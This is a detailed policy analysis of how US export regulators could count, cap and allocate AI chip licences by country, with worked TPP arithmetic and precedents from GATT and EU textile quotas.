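A frequently updated dashboard would help exporters, but it could also let them work out each other's sales. BIS said it would publish only aggregate figures, which protects companies when there are many sellers but gives little protection when there are few.

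Suppose two companies sell large orders of AI chips to Uruguay. Company A has licences for 40 million TPP and the dashboard shows a total of 190 million, so it can work out that company B has licences for the other 150 million, the equivalent of 9,500 H100s. At the next update the total rises to 221.6 million. Company A has received no new licence, so company B must have won an order for 31.6 million TPP, which is 2,000 H100s or about 530 GB300s. Company A can't tell from the TPP figure which chip the customer bought, but it now knows the size of the deal and roughly when BIS approved it.

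BIS could blur the figures, but every way of doing so makes the dashboard less useful. It could update the dashboard once a quarter, which merges several licences into one change but also leaves more of them unreported between updates. Or it could publish bands, such as "under half full", "half to 90 per cent" and "over 90 per cent". Chile, at 640 million, would then be in the middle band, and the exporter with the order for 94.8 million would learn only that between 79 million and 395 million remained, so it could not tell whether the order would fit. For a market with one or two sellers, BIS might do better to publish nothing and answer individual enquiries, although telling an exporter that its order would not fit also reveals some information.

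### The cost of counting by licence

BIS estimated that the whole diffusion rule would add 800 submissions to its paperwork, and said the total would stay within the burdens already approved. If all 800 were ordinary licence applications, which BIS estimated at 29.6 minutes each, they would take the entire industry about 395 hours, or roughly ten weeks' work for one person. If they were all submissions under a licence exception, which BIS estimated at 1.5 hours each, they would take 1,200 hours.

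The estimates of 800 submissions and half an hour per form both look low. The White House had expected most orders to go through the small-order exception, which required exporters to send BIS a buyer's certificate within 30 days of each export. ITIF counted more than 140 countries outside the exempt group, so if six buyers in each country had placed one small order each, exporters would have made more than 800 submissions before anyone applied for a licence. The half-hour covers only filling in the form, not checking the customer, drawing up the contract or answering BIS's questions.

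Adding up the sales would have taken BIS very little work, since it already held the approved applications in its own system. Most of the work would have been in reviewing applications. The Semiconductor Industry Association thought it unclear whether BIS had the resources to run the rule while the federal government was cutting staff. CSIS was also uncertain about BIS's capacity, and asked how it could keep an up-to-date record of the allowance left in each country. An application does not enter the total until an official has decided it, so slow decisions leave the total out of date. If companies apply for 50 million TPP a month for one country and BIS takes four months over each application, then 200 million TPP of demand, a quarter of the cap, is missing from the total at any time.

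The law firm ArentFox Schiff predicted in *The Parting Blow* that one allocation for every country, "be it India or the Solomon Islands", would be a compliance nightmare for everyone, including BIS. The uniform figure can fairly be criticised as policy, but it makes counting easier, because BIS would compare every country's total with the same number unless a government had negotiated a higher one. BIS would probably never need to check the Solomon Islands' total closely. Problems would arise in a few large markets where applications arrived faster than BIS could decide them, and a higher cap would delay those problems but not prevent them.

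#### Counting the same chips twice

The most fundamental objection is that adding up licences may count the same goods more than once, because a licence authorises a movement of goods and the same goods may move again.

The Semiconductor Industry Association gave the example of chip production. A chip begins as one of many small rectangles, called dies, on a silicon wafer. One company makes the wafer, another may cut and package the dies, and a third may test them, often in different countries. A day after the diffusion rule, BIS published a second rule, under which it presumed that dies made with advanced processes were controlled AI chips unless a company could show otherwise. The association argued that the dies' computing power would then count against a cap repeatedly as they moved, and that countries with large packaging industries would exceed their caps without anyone installing a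 server.

BIS's exception for factories and warehouses would have kept many of these movements out of the count. But the association pointed out that the exception did not cover repair and refurbishment, which BIS's regulations class as "use" of a product, not production. A Malaysian workshop that received 1,000 faulty H100s for repair under a licence would therefore have added 15.8 million TPP to Malaysia's total, even though it was going to send the chips back.

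The association also wrote that if BIS had not approved a die's designer, the factory was not allowed to rely on the designer's specifications. The factory then had nothing from which to calculate the TPP that the application asked for.

The industry also worried about replacement parts. If a data centre replaces 1,000 failed H100s and no licence exception applies, the licence for the new chips adds 15.8 million TPP to the country's total, though the number of working chips stays the same. BIS had said that chips lost to failure, damage or resale would stop counting, so the association was not quite right to complain that the caps took no account of one-for-one replacements. But BIS adds the new chips automatically when it issues the licence, and subtracts the failed ones only when it learns of the failure. Until then the country appears to have 1,000 more chips than it does. A resale between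 two Brazilian companies raises the same problem, because a transfer within a country also needed a licence.

These errors mostly raise the total, so a country would have appeared to reach its cap too early. That is the safer kind of error for a regulator worried about too many chips going abroad, but BIS could have refused sales that were within the cap. Good records could remove most of these errors. BIS would need to mark each licence as a new import, a temporary import, a replacement or a transfer of chips already counted, and add only the new imports to the total.

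### What BIS could add up after November 2026

When BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule, it gave up the worldwide licence requirement that a complete count of sales depended on. Sellers now have to file for fewer destinations, but BIS kept its jurisdiction over foreign-made chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a company cannot escape the new controls by building American chips into servers abroad.

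Under the 2026 remote-access rule, BIS still gets a record of most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The record is a licence application or, if the recipient is American-owned, a monthly report. The reports cover purchases by the big American cloud operators, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, according to Head Topics' *US tightens AI chip export rules*.

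Under the reporting provision, as the National Law Review sets it out, a report must give:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the export classification, product name and stock-keeping unit (the seller's code for a product model)
- the TPP, the quantity and the date of the transaction

This is more than BIS needs for a national total. If, in one month, sellers reported 5,000 GB300s for American cloud companies in Malaysia and BIS licensed 2,000 more for Malaysian firms, the total would be about 419 million TPP, more than half of the old three-year cap.

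The count would be wider in one respect than the one planned in 2025, which left out validated companies. Those would have included the large American operators, whose purchases are the ones sellers must now report. The arithmetic has not changed. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the new rule defines "aggregate TPP" as the sum of the TPP of the items in the group.

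However, the total combines reports of dated transactions with licences, which only permit sales. It therefore includes licensed chips before they ship, and still includes them if the deal collapses. Reports are also not due until the first business day of the following month, so BIS may not learn of a sale made on 2 December 2026 until 4 January 2027.

Double counting is a problem here too. The required details include a product code, which identifies the model, but no serial number, which would identify the individual chip. If an assembler reports selling 1,000 GB300s to a distributor for an American company in Singapore, and the distributor reports passing them on, BIS receives two reports of 1,000 identical products. An official would have to match the parties, quantities and dates to see that they are the same chips. A field for the serial numbers, or for the number of an earlier report,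 would show this directly.

For other countries the records vary:

| Destination | What the seller must file | What BIS could add up |
|---|---|---|
| The five countries, American-owned recipient | Monthly report | Sales made |
| The five countries, any other recipient | Licence application | Sales licensed |
| Countries already under licence controls (groups D:1, D:4 and D:5) | Licence application | Sales licensed |
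| United Arab Emirates | Licence application, except for pre-approved companies | Part of sales |
| Most other countries, such as Chile | As a rule, nothing | Nothing |

The third row comes from BIS's older country groups, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that countries in certain trusted groups are exempt from the requirement even if they also appear in one of these. The Emirates have a separate licence requirement, which exempts transactions solely between pre-approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). In the last row, a seller still needs a licence to supply a data centre it knows is above the remote-access threshold of 12 million TPP. Otherwise, a company can send 50,000 H100s to Chile and BIS will have nothing to count.

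Even for the five countries, BIS's new records begin only on 19 November 2026. They omit goods already on their way that day, which sellers had 30 days to deliver under the old terms. They also omit the chips already in Malaysia's data centres and some shipments under the surviving exceptions, such as the one for manufacturing. A cap on new sales could ignore the older chips, as BIS did in 2025, but a cap on all the computing power in a country would have to count them.

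The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can cover more countries without writing a new system. Under its rule, the Commerce Secretary may add countries to the five already covered after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Each added country's sales would then go into the same applications and monthly reports. But sellers send this information to BIS, and Malaysia's customs officers depend on BIS agreeing to share it. They want the importers' names so that they can register the equipment and see whether anyone ships it out again.

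## Deciding whether an order counts when it is signed, licensed, shipped or installed

A large order of AI chips can take many months to go from contract to working data centre. The buyer signs a purchase order, the seller applies for a licence, BIS decides, the chips leave a factory or warehouse, and technicians install the servers. The order could count against a country's cap at any of these steps. ITIF asked whether a contract for a country's whole annual allowance would shut out other sellers before anyone had delivered a chip. The answer depends on which step the drafters choose, and two officials with the same documents can reach opposite decisions if they count different ones.

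### One application, four totals

Suppose a country has a cap of 790 million TPP. Firm A has signed contracts there for 500 million. BIS has licensed 300 million of that, and A has shipped 100 million. Firm B has licences for 350 million and has shipped all of it. B's customers have installed 200 million, and A's customers have installed nothing. Firm C now applies to sell 200 million TPP, about 12,700 H100s.

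| Event that officials count | Firm A | Firm B | Total | Room left for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract signed | 500 | 350 | 850 | None (60 over) |
| Licence issued | 300 | 350 | 650 | 140 |
| Chips shipped | 100 | 350 | 450 | 340 |
| Chips installed | 0 | 200 | 200 | 590 |

(All figures are in million TPP.)

If officials count contracts, the country was already over its cap before C applied, so they refuse its application. If they count licences, C's order is 60 million too large, though an order of up to 8,900 H100s would fit.

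If officials count shipments, C's order fits easily and they approve it. A then ships the other 200 million under the licence it already holds, C ships its own 200 million, and the total reaches 850 million. Nobody has broken a rule, but the country is 60 million TPP over its cap, or about 3,800 H100s. By this method, officials could have licensed 340 million instead of 200 million, and the total would have reached 990 million. The total can therefore exceed the cap by up to 200 million TPP, the amount that A had a licence for but had not shipped.

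Counting installed chips leaves even more room for error, because officials could license another 590 million on top of the 650 million already licensed, and the country would end up with 1,240 million.

### Counting contracts

If a seller's contract reserved a place under the cap, the seller could order components and its customer could start building without the risk that a competitor's order would fill the cap first. Officials would also never promise the same part of the cap twice.

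If orders counted when signed, a company could block its competitors by finding a friendly buyer and signing for 790 million TPP with a generous cancellation clause, leaving no room under the cap for other sellers. BIS also sees contracts only when a seller applies for a licence, so it would need a register of contracts and a way to identify the serious ones.

Trade officials dealt with a similar problem in 1950, when members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 trade treaty that the World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers, adopted a code of good practice for import and export restrictions. The WTO's commentary on the treaty's quota rules, *Article XIII Non-Discriminatory Administration of Quantitative Restrictions*, reproduces the code. Governments were not to apply a new restriction to goods that the buyer had already paid for "in substantial part", or that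 were covered by an irrevocable letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay that the buyer cannot cancel. A confirmed order without that backing received only case-by-case consideration, and only if the seller could not sell the goods elsewhere without an appreciable loss.

The code was advisory, but its test suits chips fairly well. A buyer who has paid half the price of 5,000 H100s has shown more commitment than one who has only signed a form. The resale condition would rule out most orders backed only by a signature, since a seller of scarce AI chips can usually find another customer. But the code was meant to ease the start of a new restriction, and checking payments and bank documents for every order over three years would be much more work for officials.

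### Counting shipments and the blocked pullovers of 2005

Shipment is a better-documented event. The European Union's textile rules, as amended by *Council Regulation (EC) No 2200/2004*, treated goods as shipped on the day they were loaded on to the exporting aircraft, vehicle or vessel in the country of origin. An importer could prove the date with a bill of lading, the carrier's receipt for the cargo. Counting shipments also leaves out deals that fall through before the goods are sent. However, sellers may learn only after shipping that their goods exceed the cap.

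This happened in Europe in 2005. Worldwide quotas on textiles ended on 1 January that year, and in the first four months EU imports of Chinese pullovers rose by 530 per cent and of Chinese trousers by 413 per cent. On 10 June the EU and China agreed new limits on ten categories of goods. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1084/2005* (2005) put them into law a month later. It treated goods differently according to when they had left China:

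| Loaded in China | Admitted to the EU? | Counted against the 2005 limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 11 June | Yes | No |
| 11 June to 12 July | Yes, even if the limit was full | Yes |
| From 13 July | Only while room remained | Yes |

The goods in the middle row used up quota that later shipments needed. China's export licensing system, which could have held goods back at the factory, started only on 20 July. In the week before that, exporters could ship clothes to Europe without a Chinese licence, but they had no assurance that Europe would let them in.

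Several limits were soon reached. The German broadcaster DW reported that customs had impounded pullovers, trousers, bras and tons of flax yarn at European ports. Up to 80 million garments piled up in warehouses and at customs checkpoints, according to Yan's *3,000 firms win bid for textile exports to EU* (2005). The regulations used the date of loading, regardless of when a shop had placed its order, but European retailers had very likely ordered many of the goods that left China in July before they heard of the June agreement.

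The EU let the goods in by raising its 2005 limits. After talks with China on 5 September, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1478/2005* (2005) raised the limit for pullovers from 69 million to 119 million and the limit for trousers from 104 million to 124 million. Smaller increases for T-shirts, blouses, dresses and bras brought the total increase to about 95 million pieces. The Commission also cut the 2006 limits for pullovers, trousers and bras by about 25 million pieces in all, so importers were in effect borrowing part of the increase from the following year. In case this was not enough, the regulation also let the Commission issue extra import licences for goods loaded in that one week in July.

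A chip cap that counted shipments would run the same risk with more expensive goods. If 4,000 H100s reached Malaysia a day after the country's total hit the cap, someone would have to send them back, store them while they lost value to newer chips, or raise the cap. Europe raised its clothing limits about three months after agreeing to them. A government that capped chips for security reasons might hold out longer than one protecting clothing factories, but buyers who had broken no rule when they ordered would make the same complaint.

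### Counting licences, as the 2025 rule did

BIS chose to count licences, which mostly avoids this problem because a seller may not ship until BIS has set aside room under the cap for the order. In the example, BIS would record 650 million TPP and have 140 million left, and A's unshipped chips would count the same as B's delivered ones. BIS also sets the date and quantity on each licence, so it does not depend on anyone else's report and, if it adds correctly, cannot license more than the cap.

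This gives ITIF a fairly clear answer. A signed contract for 25,000 H100s, or 395 million TPP, uses none of the country's three-year cap. Once BIS licenses it, half of the cap is unavailable to competitors, even if the seller has not shipped any chips. An unfilled order can therefore still shut out other firms, but only after officials have examined it.

#### The purchase order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to stop companies from reserving room under a cap for sales they had not secured. Each application had to include a purchase order, or an equivalent firm contract, for the volume the seller wanted to export, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered. A seller that hoped to sell 10,000 H100s but had an order for only 2,000 could reserve 31.6 million TPP, not 158 million.

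The buyer and seller could sign an order that became binding only when BIS approved the licence. Otherwise, the seller would have had to risk promising chips it might not be allowed to ship, because BIS would not consider a licence without an order.

A buyer might want the right to cancel if its loan falls through or its building is late. BIS asked for a "firm" agreement but did not define how many such rights it could include. A contract that lets the buyer cancel for a small fee would more or less meet the wording, while reserving room under the cap for a sale that may never happen. A drafter could close this gap by borrowing from the 1950 code and requiring a substantial deposit, though that would favour buyers with cash.

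#### One year to ship

BIS also shortened export licences for the most advanced chips from the usual four years to one, the term it already gave goods that it controls because they are in short supply. The seller had to export everything within that year, ask for a longer period when applying, or request an extension later.

A short licence term limits hoarding but suits some projects badly. Suppose a data centre in Brazil plans to take 30,000 H100s (474 million TPP) in two equal batches, a year apart. If the owner gets a one-year licence for the first batch, it cannot be sure that Brazil's cap will have room for the second. If it gets a two-year licence for both, it holds 60 per cent of the cap for two years, including 237 million TPP that it does not need until the second year.

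The 1950 code favoured the buyer on this point. It recommended that a licence last long enough for the maker to produce and deliver the goods, and that officials consider renewal requests sympathetically when exceptional circumstances had prevented the licence's use. Those practices are reasonable when one firm's licence doesn't affect other traders, but under a cap every extension for one firm keeps others waiting.

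### Licences that nobody uses

Suppose firm A's customer goes bankrupt when A has shipped only 100 million of its licensed 300 million TPP, and the licence expires. Does the other 200 million become available again under the country's cap?

Neither the country-cap paragraph nor the explanation of the cap from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addresses what happens to the unused part of a licence. The paragraph says BIS would total the TPP licensed to a country "cumulatively beginning in 2025". Under a literal reading, the unused 200 million TPP stays in the total permanently, and the country reaches its cap after receiving only 590 million. But BIS also described the cap as a limit on installed chips, and chips that never left the factory cannot be installed. It is therefore more sensible to return the unused part to the country's allowance. BIS would probably have done so the first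 time a large licence lapsed, but exporters had no way of knowing that.

To return the unused part, BIS would have to learn how much A had shipped. The licence does not show this. American export filings would show it for chips sent from the United States, but not for servers sent from Taiwan to Malaysia. The simplest remedy is to make each licence holder report its shipments and file a final figure when the licence ends. Until the report arrives, BIS keeps the full amount on the books. It would then calculate the room left as

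room = cap − chips shipped − chips licensed but not yet shipped + credits for chips that have gone

For the example country, ignoring credits, that is 790 − 450 − 200 = 140 million TPP. If A ships another 50 million before its licence expires and abandons the rest, the result rises to 790 − 500 − 0 = 290 million. C's order for 200 million, which was too large a few months earlier, would then fit.

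BIS could instead license more than the cap, on the assumption that some sales will fail. The gap between licences and deliveries can be large. The Department of Energy has authorised exports of far more liquefied natural gas than the United States ships, because companies seek authorisation before they have financed or built the terminals, and some never build them. If those authorisations counted against a national limit, the limit would appear to have been reached even though much of the gas was never exported.

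The gap should be smaller for chips, because an exporter with a purchase order and a year to ship is selling a product already in production and does not have to build a port first. That makes overbooking, or licensing more than the cap, less useful, and the small number of orders makes it risky. If BIS expected nine tenths of licensed TPP to ship, it could license 878 million under a cap of 790 million. That average might be reliable across hundreds of orders, as it is for an airline with hundreds of passengers, but not for a country whose cap consists of five orders of 158 million TPP each, where one order that unexpectedly goes ahead is a fifth of the cap.

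### Installed base and the credit for lost chips

The country-cap paragraph described the total in two ways that do not match. BIS called the cap a "permitted cumulative installed base", which means the chips in place in the country, but a sentence later said it would measure progress by adding up licences. A country could have licences for the full 790 million TPP when sellers had delivered 600 million, and 50 million of that had since failed. BIS would then refuse every new application, although the installed base was only 550 million.

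BIS wrote that its cap on installed base included TPP installed in earlier years, so a country would not get a fresh allowance each time BIS set a new figure. If BIS had raised the limit to 1,000 million TPP for 2028, a country that had used its 790 million could have added 210 million. By contrast, the EU's limits on pullovers counted each year's imports separately, so importers who brought in the full amount in 2006 could also bring in the full 2007 amount.

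A cap on the chips in place in a country has to subtract chips that are no longer there or no longer work, as well as add new ones. BIS promised to stop counting chips after loss, damage, failure, relocation or resale, but for countries this promise appeared only in the preamble, the explanation that an agency publishes alongside a regulation. The binding text included it in the paragraph on validated companies but not in the paragraph on country caps. BIS would presumably have kept the promise, but a company that wanted a credit for a country would have had to rely on the preamble instead of the regulation itself.

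Validated companies had to send BIS a full account of their chips every February and August, including those that had failed, moved or been sold. This gave them a regular way to tell BIS about chips that had left service. The cap provisions required no such report from ordinary buyers. A Chilean university whose servers burned would have had to work out for itself whom to tell, and BIS would have needed proof that the chips had really left service.

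The five reasons on BIS's list are not alike, either. A failed chip no longer computes anything, so subtracting it is right. A resold or relocated chip still works, and BIS has to pair each subtraction with an addition somewhere else:

| What happens to 1,000 H100s in Brazil | Brazil's total | Other entry needed |
|---|---|---|
| They fail and the owner scraps them | −15.8 million | None |
| The owner sells them to another Brazilian firm under a licence | −15.8 million | +15.8 million for Brazil, from the buyer's licence |
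| The owner moves them to Chile under a licence | −15.8 million | +15.8 million for Chile |
| Thieves take them | −15.8 million, on BIS's wording | Unknown |

If BIS credited the second sale without recording the buyer's licence, Brazil could import 1,000 extra H100s each time an owner sold some to a neighbour.

The last row is the most troubling because BIS adopted the caps partly to limit how many chips could be diverted to China. If "loss" includes theft, every stolen H100 frees room for a replacement, which can also be stolen. A country could lose 10,000 chips a year without getting closer to its cap, and countries that lost more chips could import more. A drafter could avoid this by giving no credit for missing chips until investigators had found out where they went, and none at all if they had gone to an embargoed country. This would be harsh on honest owners who had been robbed, because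 their replacements would use up more of the allowance, but giving credit for stolen chips would defeat one of the cap's main purposes.

### Goods already on their way when the count begins

Some chips will be in transit when a cap takes effect. Under the binding text of the 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) totals licences cumulatively from 2025. This settles the doubts that the preamble and the BIS web page left about start dates and calendar years. In the preamble, however, BIS wrote that it would count exports and re-exports from the day the rule took effect.

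Whether the cap counts exports or licences can make a large difference to a country's total. Exports of advanced chips to some countries already needed a licence before 2025, and those licences generally lasted four years. Suppose BIS licensed the export of 100 million TPP, or 13 per cent of the cap, to one of these countries in November 2024, and the seller shipped the chips in March 2025. The chips would count under the preamble's wording, because the export took place after the effective date, but not under the regulation's, because BIS issued the licence in 2024.

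The yearly limit on small orders was similarly ambiguous for shipments around the end of the year. BIS limited the "exports and reexports" made to a buyer in a calendar year in one paragraph, but counted the chips the buyer had "received" in the definition. Servers that leave Taiwan on 29 December and arrive in Peru on 4 January count towards the old year under the first wording and the new year under the second.

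A transitional clause let sellers complete some deliveries under the old terms until 16 June 2025. It covered chips that had previously needed no licence and were already aboard a carrier on their way to a port on 15 May, when compliance became compulsory. Like other sales made without a licence, these sales would have been missing from BIS's total.

Article XIII of GATT handles import quotas differently. The importing government must publish the quota in advance and may not turn away goods that were already en route when it did so, but it may count them against the current quota and, where necessary, the next one. Chile proposed the protection for goods en route in 1946. During the negotiations, a delegate described a boat arriving with the whole permitted quantity and a second boat arriving a day later. If the second was already at sea when the government announced the quota, it must be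 let in, and the country exceeds its limit.

For chips, this would mean that a country at 700 million TPP, with two consignments of 60 million already at sea, would receive both and reach 820 million, which is 30 million over the cap. BIS would subtract that 30 million from the country's allowance for the next period. All the chips would be counted, and no servers would be stranded in transit. This approach would also have counted the chips that BIS's transitional clause left out.

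In two disputes over Chilean apples, trade panels distinguished goods on their way from goods merely ordered. In the first, the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, had suspended apple imports from Chile when Chilean exporters held contracts for 60,500 tonnes. A GATT panel found in 1980 that the Community had respected the rule on goods en route because it had admitted the apples already on board ship. The rule did not protect apples that were under contract but not yet shipped. In the second, the Community admitted apples at sea only if they already had an import licence. According to the WTO commentary, a panel ruled in 1989 that the Community had no basis for adding that condition, since the apples needed only to be on board and bound for the Community.

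The 1989 panel also objected that the Community had announced Chile's quota share and declared it full on the same day. It held that a quota must apply to a future period. BIS would have come close to doing the same if it had counted chips already abroad, because the cap would already have been full on the day of publication for any country with more than 50,000 H100s. GATT extends the principles of Article XIII to export restrictions only "in so far as applicable", and the United States would probably defend chip controls under the treaty's separate exception for national security. The panels' reasoning would therefore be a guide for drafting a chip cap but would not bind the American government.

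## Sharing out licences when requests exceed the cap

An order counted against the 2025 cap once BIS had licensed it, so it mattered a lot whose order BIS licensed first. In ITIF's example, three American companies each apply to ship 10,000 GPUs under an annual cap of 25,000. Suppose the companies, A, B and C, file in that order, each with a firm purchase order from a respectable customer, and BIS has no security reason to refuse any of them. Their requests exceed the cap by 5,000 GPUs, so at least one company must get fewer than it requested.

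The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said only that it would presume approval until a country's cap was full and then switch to a policy of denial. After BIS licenses A and B, the count is 20,000, which is below the cap. C's application therefore seems to qualify for approval, but licensing all of it would take the country over the cap, to 30,000.

BIS's explanation did not cover an application that only partly fits under the limit. BIS could have licensed all 10,000 chips and accepted the overshoot. It could have licensed 5,000, though C's customer had ordered twice as many and might not want half a cluster. Or it could have refused C outright and left the remaining 5,000 chips available, in which case a company that applied a month later for 4,000 would have got a licence.

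The explanation had no tie-break for simultaneous applications either. Approving applications until the cap is full and denying them afterwards amounts to first come, first served, except that the date of BIS's decision mattered more than the date of filing. Suppose firm A files on 3 March for a new Brazilian company whose owners BIS wants to trace, and firm B files on 10 March for a well-known bank. BIS might license B in April and still be asking A questions in June. If the cap fills in May, A loses its place to firms that filed after it. BIS could have reserved room from the filing date, but then every weak application would have blocked good ones until BIS refused it.

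### The same orders under different methods

**First come, first served** gives A and B 10,000 chips each and C 5,000, if BIS trims the last order. It is the simplest method to run, since BIS needs only filing dates and its own running total. It favours exporters with in-house lawyers and customers whom BIS already knows, and it rewards filing before a deal is finished. Applicants in the first few months can also use up an allowance meant to last three years. BIS could have released the cap in portions, but the 2025 cap was too small for that to work well. A yearly portion, a third of 790 million TPP, would have been about 16,700 H100s, enough to fill only one of ITIF's three orders. A quarterly portion would have been about 4,200, too small for any order of 10,000.

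**Pro rata** division cuts every request in the same proportion:

licence = request × (cap ÷ sum of all requests)

If firms A, B and C each request 10,000 chips under a cap of 25,000, sharing in proportion to requests gives each firm 8,333. Servers usually hold eight chips, so in practice each gets 1,041 servers, or 8,328 chips. This seems fair when requests are honest, but it rewards exaggeration. If A asks for 30,000 instead, requests total 50,000 and the cap covers half of them. A gets 15,000, which is more than it wanted, and B and C get 5,000 each. Next time B and C will exaggerate too. If all three ask for 30,000, each gets 8,333 again, but a firm that asks for the 10,000 it wants while the other two ask for 30,000 gets only 3,571.

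BIS requires a purchase order, which makes exaggeration harder because A has to find a customer willing to sign for 30,000 chips. But the contract could depend on the licence, so the customer might risk little by signing. A buyer that wants 10,000 chips could also sign for the full amount with each of A, B and C to improve its chances, and BIS would then receive requests for 30,000. Officials could spot this from the buyer's name on the purchase orders, unless the buyer had ordered through three subsidiaries.

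A **common ceiling** removes most of the incentive to inflate requests. Each firm gets its full request or a fixed maximum, whichever is smaller, and officials set the maximum so that the licences just use up the cap. With a cap of 25,000, if A asks for 30,000 and the other two firms ask for 10,000 each, the maximum is 8,333, and A gets no more than if it had also asked for 10,000. If the requests are 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000, the two smaller firms get everything they asked for and the largest gets the maximum of 12,000. The economist Yves Sprumont proved in 1991 that no applicant can do better under this rule by misstating how much it wants.

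Firm A can get more chips by applying as several firms. If it files through three subsidiaries, five applicants divide the cap and A receives 15,000 chips, so BIS would have to group applicants by ultimate parent, as it did for small orders. The method also disadvantages large projects, because a firm with one customer for 20,000 chips has its request cut deeply while a firm with a customer for 5,000 gets its full request.

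Officials could also divide the cap in proportion to **past sales**. If A made 50 per cent of earlier sales to the country, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent, their shares are 12,500, 7,500 and 5,000. A asked for only 10,000, so the spare 2,500 goes to B and C in the ratio of their sales, giving them 9,000 and 6,000. Established sellers like this method because it protects their position. Firms that know in advance which years will count can sell extra chips to the country to raise their shares, so officials have to pick years that are already over. For AI chips they would also have to decide whose sales to count, because the chip maker, the server assembler and the distributor may each have sold the same 4,000 chips, and each could claim them.

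An **auction** needs no records of past sales. Suppose C would make $8,000 profit on each extra chip, B $6,000 and A $4,000, and each bids that much. C and B each get their 10,000 places, and A gets the last 5,000. If everyone pays the highest losing bid, A's $4,000, the government collects $100 million. China has used a tender to share out part of its textile export quotas.

For AI chips, though, an auction tends to favour smugglers, who can outbid honest data centres because they can resell chips in China at a large markup. BIS would therefore have to vet every customer before taking bids. American law is also an obstacle, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering a licence application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Congress could change the Act, but an auction might still violate the Constitution.

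**Ranking by security or end use** comes closest to the purpose of the controls. BIS would score each customer and allocate the cap starting with the highest scores. If C is selling to a bank with guarded premises, A to a university and B to a cloud company founded last year, then C and A get 10,000 each and B gets what remains. The method favours buyers with compliance departments. Buyers can hire consultants to write an impressive security plan, and one that promises medical research can rent out the chips for something else a year later. BIS would need more information for this than for any other method, because it would have to compare buyers as well as decide whether each is acceptable. Two reviewers may well agree that the university and the cloud company both pass but disagree about which is safer.

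Finally, BIS could **reserve part of the cap for newcomers** alongside the other methods. This matters most when BIS allocates licences by past sales, because a new firm would otherwise get nothing. Suppose C is new and A and B ask for 15,000 each, enough to use up the whole cap. With a fifth set aside, C gets 5,000 and the other two share 20,000. An established seller could set up a new company to claim the reserve, so BIS would again have to trace ownership. If no genuine newcomer applies, officials have to release the reserved share in time for someone else to use it.

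| Method | A | B | C | What BIS must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | Dates and the running total |
| Pro rata | 8,333 | 8,333 | 8,333 | All requests for the period |
| Pro rata, A asks for 30,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | Which requests are genuine |
| Common ceiling, A asks for 30,000 | 8,333 | 8,333 | 8,333 | Who owns each applicant |
| Past sales | 10,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 | Reliable sales records by country |
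| Auction | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | The bids, once it has vetted the buyers |
| Security ranking | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | A detailed assessment of every buyer |
| Fifth reserved for newcomers, A and B ask for 15,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | Ownership and past sales |

In ITIF's case the shortage is only a sixth of the requests, so several methods give two firms 10,000 each and the third 5,000, and differ only over which firm gets the 5,000. The choice of method would matter far more in a country where requests were four or five times the cap.

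### When one seller dominates

Nvidia dominates the AI chip market, although ITIF's three companies look like equals. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reported that no rival yet matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training models.

If A, B and C are server makers, they may all be selling Nvidia's chips. Nvidia then sells 25,000 chips however BIS divides the licences, so the division matters only to the server makers. In a shortage, Nvidia may also decide which of them gets chips, and a licence is little use to a server maker that can't get any.

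Suppose instead that Nvidia asks for 25,000 places and two smaller chip makers ask for 3,000 and 2,000. Pro rata division gives Nvidia 20,833 and the others 2,500 and 1,667. The small firms can still sell in the country, but each loses a sixth of what may be its only order there. A common ceiling would give them their full 3,000 and 2,000 and leave Nvidia 20,000. Dividing the places by past sales would probably give the small firms the least.

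In an auction, a dominant firm has a reason to pay more for licences than they are worth to anyone else, because keeping rivals out can let it charge higher prices. Suppose a rival would earn $4,000 a chip on the last 5,000 licences, or $20 million. Nvidia could earn the same $20 million by using those licences to sell its own chips. If keeping the rival out also let Nvidia charge $500 more for each of the other 20,000 chips, it would gain another $10 million and could outbid the rival.

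It seems better to let customers choose their chip makers than to limit each maker's share of a country's cap. If BIS held any one maker to, say, 60 per cent, and buyers there wanted little besides Nvidia chips, the other 40 per cent might go unused. Under the 2025 rule, a seller had to submit a purchase order, so the customer had already chosen its supplier before BIS saw the application. Officials were therefore choosing among customers, and a seller that lost a place under the cap did so because of who its customer was and when it filed.

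### How customs and trade agencies divide a quota

Officials who run quotas on food, steel and clothing have dealt with excess requests for decades. Their rules are mostly about imports, but the same arithmetic applies to compute licences.

The European Union runs many of its tariff quotas first come, first served. (A tariff quota admits a fixed quantity of a product at a low duty.) Import declarations rank by the day customs accepts them, and those accepted on the same day rank equally. If a day's declarations exceed what is left, the European Commission cuts them all in the same proportion. Suppose customs accepted A's declaration for 10,000 chips on Monday and B's and C's, for 10,000 each, on Tuesday. The 15,000 places left would cover three quarters of Tuesday's requests, so B and C would get 7,500 each. This rule settles both the tie and the straddling order, which BIS had left open.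 An importer who misses out on a tariff quota can still bring the goods in at the full duty, but a chip exporter who misses out loses the sale.

For many farm products, the EU issues import licences instead. Traders apply during a short window, and the Commission publishes an allocation coefficient, which is the quantity available divided by the quantity requested. In ITIF's case it would be 83.33 per cent. This pro rata division gives traders a reason to overstate their requests, and they have done so. For some popular poultry quotas, the coefficient has been a few per cent or less.

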